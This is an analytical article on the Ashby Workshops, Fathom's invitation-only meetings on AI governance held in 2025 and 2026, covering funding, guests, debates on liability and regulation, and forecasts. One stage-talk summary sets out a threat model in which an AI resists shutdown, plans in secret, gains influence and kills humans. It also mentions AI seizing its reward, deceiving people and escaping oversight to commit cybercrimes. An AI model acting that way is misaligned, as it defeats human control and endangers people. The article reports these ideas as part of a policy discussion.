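# Fathom's Ashby Workshops on Society's Transition to Advanced AI

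## Who runs the workshops, how they work and who attends

The Ashby Workshops are invitation-only meetings about how society should handle advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The US nonprofit Fathom organises them and invites guests from government, AI companies, other industries, universities and civil society. Fathom (2024) announced the first meeting on 23 July 2024, the day of its own public launch, and planned it for 7–9 January 2025. The second took place on 2–4 February 2026. Both were held at the Salamander Resort in Middleburg, Virginia, about an hour from Washington, according to Fathom's web page for the event, *The Ashby Workshops*. Fathom called the meeting "annual" from the start, but it does not appear to have announced one for 2027. Its home page, *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI*, carried no notice of one in October 2026.

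Fathom, which hosts the workshops, also drafts policy and promotes it to lawmakers. Its main proposal is a scheme of independent verification organizations (IVOs), private expert bodies that a government approves to assess whether AI systems meet safety standards. Fathom (2026) describes itself as the sponsor of SB 813, the California law that adopted a version of the idea. Fathom therefore has a position in the debate it convenes, and it wrote most of the public record of both meetings. Two guests have published their own accounts, the psychoanalyst Todd Essig in *From the Thick of It* and Dennis Gleeson in *AI's Role in Modern Society*.

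### Fathom's leadership and money

Fathom launched with $25 million and three founders. Blake Pierson, the first chief executive, had spent more than a decade building technology products in Silicon Valley. Julie Crabill, who ran communications, had worked in that field for two decades. Andrew Freedman, the chief strategic officer, had been a partner at a Washington government affairs firm and had implemented Colorado's system for regulating cannabis, which Fathom calls the first of its kind in the world. Freedman's experience was the closest to Fathom's later work, because Colorado had to build oversight for an industry that no regulator had handled before.

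Pierson was still chief executive in October 2025, when Fathom (2025) announced that its staff had more than doubled. The new staff included a former adviser to Secretary of State Antony Blinken and a strategist who had held senior posts at the Republican National Committee. By June 2026, Fathom's staff page listed Freedman as chief executive and Bri Treece as president, and no longer included Pierson or Crabill. Fathom now also calls Treece a co-founder, although its launch announcement named only the other three. According to *Bri Treece*, a profile on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, she was previously chief operating officer of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and founded its Action Fund, which puts technical experts in touch with governments. In October 2026, Fathom (2026) added an Executive Council of former governors,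 national security leaders and AI experts, drawn from both parties.

Fathom says that philanthropists fund it. It refuses donations from corporations, "including frontier labs and the FAANG companies", and prints this rule under its articles, including *The Paradoxes of Urgency* (2026). Frontier labs develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, and FAANG stands for Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Netflix and Google. Fathom also refuses money from foreign entities associated with "countries of concern". As worded, the rule does not exclude gifts from people who grew rich at these companies. Fathom does not publish its donors' names, so outsiders cannot check whether it has received any such gifts.

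*Fathom Ai*, a summary of Fathom's 2024 tax return by the nonprofit database Cause IQ, names no donors. US law lets charities of this type keep donors' names out of the public copy. The summary shows revenue of $12.1 million, nearly all from contributions, and expenses of $5.8 million. The revenue is about half of the $25 million announced at the launch, so donors had presumably promised some of that sum for other years. According to the summary, Fathom did no lobbying in 2024 and leaves such work to a separate body, Meridian Governance.

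Fathom's grants are easier to trace than the gifts it receives. It gave $1 million to the AI programme of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whose president, Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, was on Fathom's public guest lists for both meetings. Kindora's database entry, *Fathom AI Inc*, also lists $50,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank whose president, Zach Graves, and senior fellow Dean Ball were announced speakers in 2026. Kindora dates the grants to 2025, but Cause IQ's summary of the 2024 return includes the Carnegie grant. Fathom also counts Graves, Ball, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield among its affiliate members. There is no sign that Fathom paid anyone for an opinion. But several of its best-known guests had ties to Fathom or later acquired them, so their presence is weaker evidence of outside endorsement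 than that of guests without such ties.

### The poll and the promise of July 2024

At the launch, Fathom justified its existence with a poll it ran in consultation with Democratic pollster Molly Murphy and Republican pollster Patrick Ruffini. In the poll, 66% of voters said that the federal government "has a role to play" in developing guardrails for AI, including 72% of Democrats, 64% of independents and 60% of Republicans. Yet 57% did not trust the federal government to govern AI properly, and voters split 50% to 47% on whether AI companies could develop proper guardrails themselves. When asked whom they would trust, 65% of likely voters accepted a public-private coalition.

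These numbers describe a gap that Fathom proposed to fill, so they should be read with care. Fathom's announcement gave neither the sample size nor the full wording of the questions, though it offered a longer report for download. A "public-private coalition" is also easier to trust than a real institution, because respondents can imagine its members. Freedman's summary also went further than the figures. He said that a "vast majority" wanted government to play a crucial role and that "an even greater majority" doubted it could. In the published results, 66% endorsed a statement that mentioned a role for government but did not call it crucial, and a smaller group, 57%, had doubts.

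The first summit was to be part of the remedy. It fell between the November 2024 presidential election and the inauguration, when Washington would be turning from campaigning to governing. Fathom promised that the meeting would "produce a set of recommendations" to serve as a framework for developing and deploying AI.

### The name

The workshops take their name from W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Ashby wanted to know how a complex system keeps some vital quantity steady while its surroundings change, as a body does with its temperature. His answer relied on variety, the number of different states a system can be in. As John Naughton explains Ashby's law of requisite variety on the website Edge, a system can be stable only if its controller has at least as many possible states as the system it controls.

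Suppose the weather leaves a room 5 degrees too cold, just right or 5 degrees too warm, and a controller can only leave a heater off or switch it on to add 5 degrees. It can correct the cold days but not the hot ones, so the room still ends up at one of two temperatures. Adding a cooler of equal strength gives the controller a third response, so it can hold the room at a single temperature. In simple cases like this, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. That is 3/2 with the heater alone, which rounds up to two outcomes, and 3/3, or one, with both machines.

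Applied to AI, Ashby's law suggests that a government with only one or two kinds of response will fail to control a technology that affects hospitals, banks, schools and armies in different ways. Gleeson took this as the premise of the event and the reason for its mix of guests from different professions and political camps. The analogy is loose, because Ashby's law concerns the responses a controller can actually make, and the guests at Middleburg together control very little. A psychiatrist and a banker may think of remedies that an engineer would miss, but these add to society's variety of responses only once somebody with authority can use them.

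### How the meetings work

In the one case where the route to an invitation is public, nobody applied. Fathom had heard of the council on AI that Essig co-chairs at the American Psychoanalytic Association. Several conversations with its leaders followed, and then an invitation.

The programme combines stage sessions with work in small groups. According to Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops Report 2025* (2025), the first day in 2025 had both and the second had only stage sessions. Essig, who counted three days, described the small groups as the centre of activity. Each group had a topic and a facilitator. Fathom assigned Essig to "AI's Potential Where Markets Fall Short", while other groups took up security, law, governance and culture. The facilitators wrote down what people said, and Fathom later used the notes in its report. The 2026 meeting added more role-play. Fathom's brief on that meeting,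 *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), mentions scenario exercises and tabletop simulations, in which participants act out an invented crisis or negotiation.

Both meetings ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets guests use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there. Fathom makes exceptions for people who give explicit permission. Essig thought the rule succeeded in getting prominent guests to speak candidly. The 2025 report attributes remarks to a "first panelist" or a "second panelist", so readers of a panelist's views on government testing of AI models cannot learn whether the speaker works for a company that would have to submit to the tests. Essig mentions a public summary and a more comprehensive report for attendees only. Fathom's website now holds a short version, *The Ashby Workshops 2025 Report Highlights* (2025), and a longer one with notes on each session, which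 may be the attendees' report that Essig meant.

Gleeson's account compares the event most directly with other AI conferences. It is undated but almost certainly describes the January 2025 event, because Gleeson spent two and a half hours in a small group on law, which matches the topics Essig lists for that year. The 2026 workshops, as Fathom describes them, covered topics such as fraud and children's safety. Gleeson concedes that the format was ordinary, with expert speakers, panels, breakout groups and team exercises, but says the event stood out because "the usual suspects" did not dominate the conversation and the organisers left enough time for people to form connections they would not otherwise have made, so the group grew closer as the days passed.

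Essig's experience supports the second point better than the first. Conversation continued over meals and drinks, and many people took an interest in his worries about chatbots as therapists. But he also remembers everyone "pitching hard for attention", and when some guests told him that better algorithms were all anyone needed, the conversation tended to end. He was there because the guest list was varied, but he judged his own concerns to be "small potatoes" beside the economic and security interests.

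### The guests

Fathom counted 180 guests in 2025 and over 150 in 2026, but has published only some of their names. Its event page names eight guests from the first meeting and 48 speakers for the second, and the table gives examples from that page.

| Sector | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Jack Clark (Anthropic) | Sasha Baker (OpenAI), Owen Larter (Google DeepMind), Brian Peters (Anthropic) |
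| Government, serving or former | Patrick McHenry and Mick Mulvaney (former members of Congress), Megan Smith (former US Chief Technology Officer) | Ethan Klein (US Chief Technology Officer), Jonathan Berry (Solicitor of Labor) |
| Universities and policy institutes | Yoshua Bengio (Mila), Lawrence Lessig (Harvard), Jason Matheny (RAND), Tino Cuéllar (Carnegie Endowment) | Gillian Hadfield (Johns Hopkins), Anton Korinek (University of Virginia), Helen Toner (Center for Security and Emerging Technology), Tino Cuéllar |
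| Finance and retail | None named | Jeff McMillan (Morgan Stanley), Terah Lyons (JPMorgan Chase), Brad Thompson (Target) |
| Health | None named | David Reich (Mount Sinai), Arthur C. Evans (American Psychological Association) |
| Digital rights and internet nonprofits | None named | Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy & Technology), Nabiha Syed (Mozilla Foundation) |
| Religion and the arts | None named | Father Michael Baggot (theologian), David Zvi Kalman (Shalom Hartman Institute), Alicia Vikander (actress) |

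The 2026 list is broad by the standards of a policy meeting, and the clergy, clinicians and retailers on it support Gleeson's remark about the usual suspects. It also leans towards Washington. At least seven of the 48 speakers worked at policy institutes, including the Council on Foreign Relations and the Hoover Institution. Three leading AI companies sent policy or government affairs staff, but the list includes no one from Meta, Microsoft or xAI. It also includes no trade union officials, state legislators or representatives of foreign governments. The absence of state legislators is surprising, given that Fathom has pursued its main proposal through the states.

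Few opponents of AI seem to have attended either. Gleeson recalled that no one argued against the technology or suggested halting its development, although campaigners had been calling for a pause since 2023. A meeting without such opponents can agree on how to govern AI more easily than the country can, because its guests already agree that development should continue.

These counts are provisional because the public lists are incomplete. The 48 speakers listed for 2026 make up less than a third of the people who came, and Fathom posted their names before the event, when plans could still change. The 2025 list includes only guests who agreed to publicity. The only members of Congress on it are two former ones, but Essig writes that several current and former members attended. No union official was among the speakers announced for 2026, but Fathom's brief on that meeting mentions labor advocates,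 so workers had some voice there.

Fathom's evidence that guests valued the first meeting is two ratings on the event page. Nine out of ten said they would recommend Ashby to a peer, and nine out of ten "found immense value" in the connections they made. Fathom does not give the wording of the questions, the answer options or the number of guests who replied. Nine out of ten could mean about 162 people if all 180 guests replied, or 18 if only 20 did, and satisfied guests are usually more likely to reply. "Immense value" may have been an option guests chose from a scale or Fathom's paraphrase of something milder. The ratings agree with what Gleeson and Essig wrote about the other guests and the conversation, but both men enjoyed the event enough to write about it.

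## The January 2025 workshops: sessions, agreements and disputes

Fathom's full report on the first meeting opens with "Toward a Wide Middle Way", a summary of points of agreement. The report then gives notes on two days of stage sessions, a page or two on each of six workshops, and an appendix of rougher workshop notes. The summary is the part closest to the recommendations Fathom promised at its launch, but some of its 25 points, such as "Lack of Imagination is Holding Us Back", express attitudes rather than propose actions.

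Fathom reports no votes or head counts. It describes agreement with phrases such as "strong consensus", "guests seemed to agree" and "the prevailing sense", so readers cannot tell whether most of the 180 guests held a view or only a few vocal ones did. The workshops also ran at the same time, so if Fathom divided the guests evenly, about 30 people took part in each.

Fathom's notes on the six workshops allow a partial check of its summary. Fathom says in the summary that several groups favoured strong liability for AI systems that fail and cause harm, but the notes mention liability only in the law group, which split over who should bear it. Fathom's claim that "many if not most" guests wanted safeguards in advance has better support, because someone in the law group said that people in the room tended to favour them.

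### Leadership, security, markets, trust and government capacity

Guests in the workshop on US leadership agreed most firmly about electricity. They wanted faster permits for power plants and transmission lines, along with technology that gets more out of the existing grid. A speaker from the power industry said on stage that companies can build a data centre in 12 to 24 months, but new energy infrastructure takes three times as long. Guests disagreed about talent. Some wanted immigration reform first, and one noted that the United States had brought in Germans to build its rockets. Others wanted to find and train people in American schools, and pointed out that Amazon had retrained its own staff when it could not hire enough cloud engineers.

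The security group thought that AI companies did too little to protect their models from spies from states such as China and Russia. Its main proposal was to require companies that wanted federal contracts to watch for threats from their own employees and let the National Security Agency try to break into their systems. Participants also suggested a limited security clearance for laboratory staff, open to carefully vetted foreigners. One participant objected that none of this would matter if a company published its model for anyone to download, as some do, and the group did not solve that problem.

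Essig's group, on problems that markets do not solve, proposed changing the incentives of AI companies rather than asking engineers for one technical fix after another. The group called these problems "wicked", meaning that people disagree about how to define them and that they change as people work on them. The participants could not agree on which problems to address first. The notes call Fathom "uniquely well-positioned" for this work and suggest showcases, roundtables and summits that it might run. Fathom hosted the workshops and published the notes, so it had an interest in this conclusion.

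In the workshop on public benefit and trust, guests proposed AI lessons in schools, outside testing and certification of AI systems, and citizens' assemblies. They disagreed more about what AI would do to people than about remedies. Some hoped for personal tutors and personalised therapy, a use of chatbots that worried Essig. Others feared manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs.

The group on government capacity recommended small trials of AI in a single agency, to be extended if they worked. It also wanted a stronger Congress, which had 31,000 employees compared with about 3 million in the executive branch. AI could speed up benefit payments but also increase fraud and errors in them. A guest in the law workshop doubted that speed was desirable, because due process is supposed to slow a government down.

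### Is the law ready for AI?

The law workshop began with a problem some guests had already encountered at work. A healthcare participant who used AI tools to review contracts had found, over six to eight months, that the tools gave every customer the same advice on matters such as indemnity clauses, which decide who pays if something goes wrong. Competitors could therefore end up with the same terms without speaking to each other. US antitrust law focuses on agreements between competitors, and in this case there might be none. The participant also worried that medical equipment suppliers might change their own clauses if they learned what their rivals' contracts contained, and that hospitals would then need more insurance.

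The group next debated who should pay when AI causes harm. One guest would normally hold the user responsible, since the user decides what to do with the tool, and would hold the developer responsible only in particular cases, such as when an AI agent acting on its own damages property. The healthcare participant replied that lawyers cannot evaluate AI systems and would stop using them if they had to answer for the results. Another guest saw no difference between AI and any other software a company buys. Someone then raised the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Under that principle, the developer would be liable when the fault lies deep in the model and the user when the use was reckless, so the liable party would vary across the industry.

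Existing law offers little help. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods, and it suits goods that leave the factory nearly identical. If a kettle's design causes a fire, a court can draw conclusions about every kettle of that design. But an AI model gives different answers to different people, and other companies build products on it that its developer never sees. Guests also feared that a single state judge who had little technical knowledge could issue a sweeping injunction while a frightened public watched. They mentioned payouts of $100 million to $5 billion and thought enough of them might ruin the industry. One person said such sums gave companies a reason to prevent harm, but another answered that lawsuits move too slowly for that.

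That led to the sharpest dispute, over whether to make rules before anyone has been hurt. Supporters of early rules argued that the law already punishes an attack on Middleburg but not building a machine that could take down its computer networks, and that a lawsuit is useless after a catastrophe. Opponents said that there are infinitely many imaginable failures, and that regulators who guessed wrong would hold back an industry without making anyone safer. They wanted regulators to wait for specific market failures. Both sides could cite banking, where regulators examine banks' models in great detail but gained that power only after several global crises.

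The group leaned towards setting rules in advance for the most extreme risks, despite a worry that large companies could comply more easily than small ones. One guest suggested addressing this by applying the rules only to the companies building the most powerful models, which would exempt start-ups. This is more persuasive than a blanket case for either advance rules or waiting for evidence. Waiting makes sense mainly when courts can repair the damage afterwards.

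### A watchdog on the model of FINRA

Some guests wanted a semi-private regulator, such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms. FINRA's *2025 Industry Snapshot* (2025) describes it as a private, not-for-profit organisation funded by members' fees and supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that membership of such a body is compulsory. FINRA drafts rules for brokers, but the SEC must approve them and may add or delete rules. Approved rules have the force of law. FINRA's staff inspect firms and bring cases against those that break the rules, and a firm that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so the industry governors cannot outvote the public ones. According to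 its *Key Statistics*, FINRA filed 730 disciplinary actions in 2024, ordered $75.6 million in fines and repayments of improper gains, and expelled four firms.

Guests at Ashby liked the idea because it avoided a new government agency. In that political climate, one said, "you cannot stand up a new regulator, period." But FINRA itself relies on government. Federal law gives it its authority, and brokers obey it because they cannot trade without it and the SEC backs it. An AI version without those supports would resemble AI companies' existing voluntary groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and a guest complained that AI needed something with "more teeth". Thomas also concludes that a full version requires an act of Congress.

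Gleeson left the law workshop with the same comparison and extended it. In his version, the watchdog would analyse anonymised copies of all questions put to the major AI systems and their answers. Its economists, psychologists and sociologists would look for patterns of harm, and its fines would pay for research or public education. Such a body would learn much more about AI's effects than one that tests models only before release. It would also hold millions of private conversations, many of which would identify their authors even with the names removed.

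The idea returned in 2026 with more powerful backers. Google adopted a FINRA-like structure in its policy framework in June, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for one in July, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a government plan. Thomas, who had proposed the model that April, does not mention Ashby. FINRA is well known in Washington, so several people could have thought of the model separately.

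The administration then circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulator, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups had meanwhile urged the Senate to let government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. By December, the leading proposal in Congress was the kind of agency the guest had ruled out in January 2025. Three bills would each have created a regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

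### Three arguments from the stage

One of the unnamed speakers gave a talk on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every economically important task, and its potential effects on global security. The speaker had polled machine learning experts in 2014, and most doubted that superintelligence would ever arrive. The same experts now expected it within a decade. A country that had it could use millions of automated engineers to design cyberweapons. It might then be tempted to disable its rivals' AI projects and keep a permanent monopoly. The rivals would foresee this and cut corners on safety to build superintelligence first. The speaker compared the danger to the Cold War arms race but thought it could be worse, because development is faster and a weapons programme is hard to distinguish from a commercial one.

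The speaker then listed 12 precautions that would be worth taking even if progress stopped. They included:

- tighter export controls on chips and the tools for making them
- better security at AI companies and data centres
- identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power
- more intelligence work on foreign AI projects
- outside testing of models, and research on how to control them
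- crisis exercises for policymakers and security clearances for outside experts
- talks with China on shared dangers, such as AI in nuclear launch decisions

The speaker called these steps cheap, which is true of the exercises and clearances. But export controls cost chip companies sales, and they may convince China that it is already in the race the speaker feared, which would make the talks harder.

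Another speaker, in a talk on democracy, thought the damage had already begun. The talk started from a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "algorithmic feeds are the first at-scale misaligned AIs". A misaligned AI pursues something other than what people want from it. Social media companies earn money from attention, so their software learns which posts keep people looking. The speaker said that hateful and divisive posts do this best, so the feeds make money for the companies while harming democracy. As an example, the speaker said that support for President Nixon fell at the same rate among voters of all parties when everyone watched the same news, whereas support for Donald Trump in his first term barely moved within any political group.

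The speaker saw long-term hope only in citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study a question together, away from their social media feeds. Iceland, Ireland and France have used them. The speaker also cited Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans with a good deal of confidence in the public's political wisdom fell from 64% in 1997 to 34% in 2019. Social media alone cannot explain the decline, since the Iraq War and a financial crisis happened in the same period. Assemblies also shield only their own members from social media, and the voters and politicians who receive their advice would still be exposed to it.

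The third argument came from an AI researcher who had switched to working on reducing the risks of AI after ChatGPT was released in 2022. In an onstage conversation, the researcher described how AI could cause human extinction. A system with a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. If it were also smarter than people, it might plan in secret, gain influence through money, persuasion and advice, and then kill all humans with biological weapons once robots could run industry without them.

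Intelligence, the ability to act, and goals make such a system dangerous. The researcher wanted a "scientist AI" that would explain data and help to plan experiments but have no goals of its own. Training an AI to maximise a reward gives it a motive to seize control of the reward, and training it to imitate people teaches it to deceive as people do. The scientist AI would instead be trained to find the best explanation of the evidence, which on this view should do neither. The researcher admitted that businesses want agents that act, and that someone could easily turn a harmless system into a dangerous one.

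Compulsory insurance was meant to change those business incentives. An AI company would have to insure against the damage its systems might do, and if no insurer would cover a product, the company would have to make money another way. This could work for a large cyberattack, because insurers could estimate the losses and compensate the victims. It cannot work directly for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or claim. Insurance would reduce that risk only if the precautions that prevent ordinary disasters also prevented extinction.

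### What the guests agreed on and what they left open

According to Fathom, participants agreed particularly strongly on two points, that the United States must lead the world in AI and that society needs AI literacy and education programmes. Both are easy to accept. "Leadership" covered faster development, better governance and wider adoption, so guests who wanted to speed up and those who wanted more safety tests could support it for opposite reasons. Few people oppose education, and the summary gives no budget for it that participants might have disputed.

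Guests disagreed when they had to choose between options. Besides the quarrel over immigration and domestic talent, they could not decide whether states or the federal government should regulate AI. Small companies struggle with many different state laws, but states were acting and Congress was not. The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Congress for a national minimum that states could exceed. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would override stronger state laws.

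The guests also disagreed about a national effort like the one that followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. Fathom is inconsistent about this in its summary, reporting in one place that guests called for a government-run campaign like the Apollo programme, and in another that they disagreed about whether Washington should direct private companies as it does in a crisis.

### Three forecasts

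A panelist predicted that Donald Trump would repeal President Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his new term. Trump did so on 20 January 2025, less than two weeks after the meeting. The prediction was not difficult, since the Republican platform had promised the repeal.

Another member of the panel expected the new administration to mark the government's "AI institutes" for closure and to let AI grow with little interference. The Commerce Department kept the best-known of them, the US AI Safety Institute, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It still evaluates advanced models before release, and Thomas proposes building a regulator around it. The second prediction was less accurate. In 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily disable a new model, Fable 5. By December, the White House was ordering leading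 developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

The forecast about mathematics came from a panelist in the session on AI companies, who said that AI models had solved 2% of the problems on a very hard new test in September 2024 and 25% in December, and that within a year AI might begin to surpass the smartest people at many tasks. The figures match FrontierMath, though the research group Epoch AI didn't release that test until November 2024. The 25% was OpenAI's own result for its o3 model. Epoch measured about 10% when it tested the public version in April 2025, so the improvement was smaller in the model customers could use. Later models soon made up the difference. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI systems settled research problems that had been open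 for decades.

A panelist in the session on Washington policy doubted that AI's mathematics scores would move Congress, however high they were, and thought lawmakers would need a security or job-market shock. The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation supports that guess. Its case for new laws rested on AI systems that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, and it did not mention mathematics.

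## The February 2026 workshops: simulations, panels and conclusions

For its second meeting, Fathom asked guests which of the problems AI uniquely raises for society would take the most collective effort to solve. Much less is public about their answers than about the 2025 discussions. Fathom posted its first impressions, "The Paradoxes of Urgency", in its newsletter, *The Architecture of AI Governance*, on 12 February 2026, eight days after the meeting ended. It put the article on its website four days later and promised a full report in early March. The newsletter's archive dates the report's announcement to 5 March.

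The report is a brief on what Fathom considered "the sharpest moments" of three days. It has only a paragraph on each exercise, far less than the 2025 report has on each workshop. Fathom does not say how many people took part, who played which role or what rules they followed.

Zilberman's *Learning Enjoying and Assessing AI* (2026), a guest's account, provides a partial check on Fathom's summary. David Zilberman, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the announced speakers, posted it on 9 February, before Fathom published its first impressions, so it is independent of them. But he also drew on conversations with colleagues and friends, and used ChatGPT for editing and "contextual support". The post is therefore good evidence about the meeting only where he attributes a point to the speakers or the discussions there.

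### Talks with China

In one exercise, participants played American and Chinese negotiators in talks about AI. According to Fathom, they found that the best time for diplomacy may be when the United States is ahead, because China then has the most to gain from negotiating. Fathom calls this counterintuitive. A country in the lead might see no reason to offer anything, and a country behind might refuse to talk until it had caught up.

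Fathom does not say what the two sides were bargaining over or whether they reached a deal. Both matter because the argument holds only if the United States offers something China wants, such as access to chips, and China believes an agreement would not keep it in second place. The speaker on superintelligence in 2025 had feared that a country with a large lead would be tempted to disable its rivals' projects rather than negotiate. The announced speakers for 2026 included American specialists on China but no Chinese officials, so Americans probably played both sides, which would mean the exercise tested what Americans think China would accept.

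It may also be hard to tell which country is ahead. Zilberman describes a discussion that treated the rivalry as a competition between industrial systems, not a narrow race for better technology. In Zilberman's analysis, the United States is stronger in research, capital markets and alliances, while China has the larger workforce, more manufacturing and faster deployment. Each government could conclude from its own strengths that its position would improve over time.

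The negotiators also found it impossible to bargain abroad without a unified position on AI at home. A promise to restrict AI means little if Congress or the states won't carry it out. But "impossible" is probably too strong, because American presidents signed nuclear arms treaties with the Soviet Union while politicians at home argued over them.

A panel of former White House AI officials from the Biden and Trump administrations showed how far the country was from a unified position. One official argued that continued AI progress was likely enough to justify early measures such as export controls. The other wanted policies flexible enough to suit several possible technical futures. Fathom describes a genuine disagreement about whether America's advantage comes from controlling AI capabilities or from spreading them. It does not say which official took which side.

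Much of this dispute depends on whether more computing power will keep producing much better AI. If it does, denying chips to a rival could preserve a large lead. If progress slows, the controls achieve little and encourage China to make its own chips. A government that waits to find out may act too late for the controls to work.

Zilberman was struck instead by the "policy continuity" between the two administrations. The accounts are compatible, because Zilberman was thinking mainly of the shared aim of American leadership in AI, which the 2025 guests had also endorsed. Zilberman also saw differences in method. Biden's policy emphasised safety, accountability and clean energy for data centres, while Trump's emphasised competitiveness, deregulation and faster permits. Zilberman thought export controls might slow China slightly but could not replace investment at home and with allies. Zilberman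 also thought tariffs and limits on skilled immigration were weakening those alliances.

### The pace of change and the future of work

National security specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared a panel, which Fathom describes as rare. They agreed that even the people building AI struggle to explain to policymakers and the public how quickly it is changing. One speaker wanted to convey "how crazy fast this feels" from the inside. Fathom writes that political support for new rules will come more slowly if people don't understand this pace. The 2025 panelist was more pessimistic, expecting Congress to wait for a shock.

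AI companies benefit when investors and customers believe that progress is fast, so their own accounts of it are more convincing when outsiders can check them, for example with public tests. AI solved 4.4% of the problems on SWE-bench, a programming test, in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024, according to *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future*, an April 2026 article by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, another announced speaker.

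Under the workforce panel, Fathom reports Anthropic's own figure that, as of February 2026, it did 100% of its coding with its model Claude, up from 40–60% five months earlier. It is unclear from the wording whether Claude wrote every line or engineers used it on every task. By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the other leading AI companies too.

The figure does not measure any increase in Anthropic's output or any fall in the number of engineers it needed. Zilberman reports much smaller effects from studies that presenters cited at the meeting. AI often made software tasks 20–30% faster, and it cut the time spent on routine work, such as drafting and summarising, by 20–50%. An engineer can have a model write all the code and still spend most of the day deciding what to build and checking the result. The workforce panel also heard that organisations were not getting the returns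 they expected from AI, because they had to change how people worked as well as install the technology.

One person at the panel said that worker anxiety was "through the roof". The audience was visibly uncomfortable when a panelist suggested preparing for AI that could substitute very well for human workers. A separate exercise asked participants to respond to a scenario in which AI can effectively replace every job by 2030. They came with programmes in mind, such as unemployment insurance, retraining and universal basic income, but ended up asking what human participation in the economy is for. Fathom thinks this shift may be the exercise's most important insight, and mentions no policy that the participants agreed on.

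The scenario pushed them towards that question. If AI can do every job, retraining no longer leads to work, and unemployment insurance, which is meant to support people between jobs, no longer fits their situation. A basic income could still cover people's bills, but it would not give them something to do with their days. Participants in a milder scenario would have had more reason to discuss which programmes to expand and how to pay for them.

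Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes an exercise that used two versions of 2030. In the slow one, people work fewer hours than they would like or their earnings become less steady. In the fast one, jobs disappear more quickly than new ones replace them. Participants can look for measures that help in both. O'Reilly recommends the same approach with four futures, which differ in how strongly AI affects the economy and whether companies use it to cut costs or to do things they could not do before.

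Evidence of AI's effect on jobs was mixed enough in early 2026 to justify planning for several futures. O'Reilly cites a Stanford study in which employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% from its peak while older developers did fine, and a study of 25,000 Danish workers that found no measurable effect of AI on earnings or hours. O'Reilly also cites the economist Alex Imas, who expects spending to shift towards teachers, nurses, artisans and others whose human presence is part of what customers pay for. On that view, people could still have jobs even if AI were able to do all of them. Fathom's scenario concerned only what AI could do, so participants might have discussed which jobs people would want humans to keep doing, but Fathom does not say whether they did.

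### Fraud and children's safety

The fraud workshop dealt with harm that was already happening. Scammers can use AI to imitate a relative's voice on the phone, so knowing about fraud or being good with technology no longer protects people. One participant said there was now "a scam for everybody". Fathom puts the domestic cost of AI-powered fraud at hundreds of billions, presumably of dollars a year, but gives no source. Any such total requires guessing at unreported losses and separating frauds that used AI from those that did not.

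Participants agreed that the country urgently needed new systems for verifying identity, more sharing of data between industries, and interventions at moments of high risk. For example, a bank might hold an unusually large transfer until it had called the customer back. That would protect people who believed the voice they heard, which better education cannot do. But Fathom does not mention that banks, telephone companies and shops would learn more about their customers, or that honest people would have to prove their identity more often.

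At the meeting, Zilberman saw technologies that showed how hard fabricated data had become to spot, and tools that made some kinds of fakery easier to detect. Zilberman preferred clear signals about where information came from and whether anyone had altered it. Such signals suit photographs and articles better than a scam phone call imitating a frightened grandchild, when the victim has only minutes to decide.

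The group on children's safety designed an independent body to rate AI products for children. The body would be inclusive and apolitical, with access to companies' proprietary data. At the end, however, participants concluded that no rating system would anticipate the most dangerous interactions and no regulator would see them in time.

They had good reason for doubt, because a chatbot's answers vary from child to child, which makes it harder to rate than a film, and a harmful relationship with one may develop over months of private conversation. Some products may also do harm without malfunctioning, and a reviewer who looked only for faults would approve them. In May, Fathom published an essay on companion chatbots, which offer users company, and asked how to put guardrails on a system that was working exactly as intended.

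Access to company data could help the body find patterns of harm after release and change a rating, but this would come too late for the first children affected. Fathom concludes that governance alone cannot close the gap but does not say what else would. Zilberman suggests continuous monitoring and cooperation between teachers, companies and families. The group's doubt also applies to the IVOs that Fathom promotes, which would assess AI systems from outside in much the same way.

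### Fathom's five conclusions

Fathom ends its brief with five conclusions and attaches a recommendation to each.

| Conclusion | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Institutions, not technology, now limit the responsible use of AI | Build independent verification, with IVOs as the framework |
| Trust matters most to whether AI brings progress, and the means to build it do not yet exist | Make child safety and fraud prevention immediate priorities |
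| Disruption of work was the most unsettling topic, and nobody agrees on what is coming | Prepare workers and institutions together, with safety nets that grow as technology changes |
| Early choices shape the long term, and delay is also a choice | Fund uses of AI with large public benefits and give safety researchers legal protection |
| People kept asking what AI should be for, which is not a technical question | Measure AI's effects on agency, creativity, relationships and meaning as well as its capabilities |

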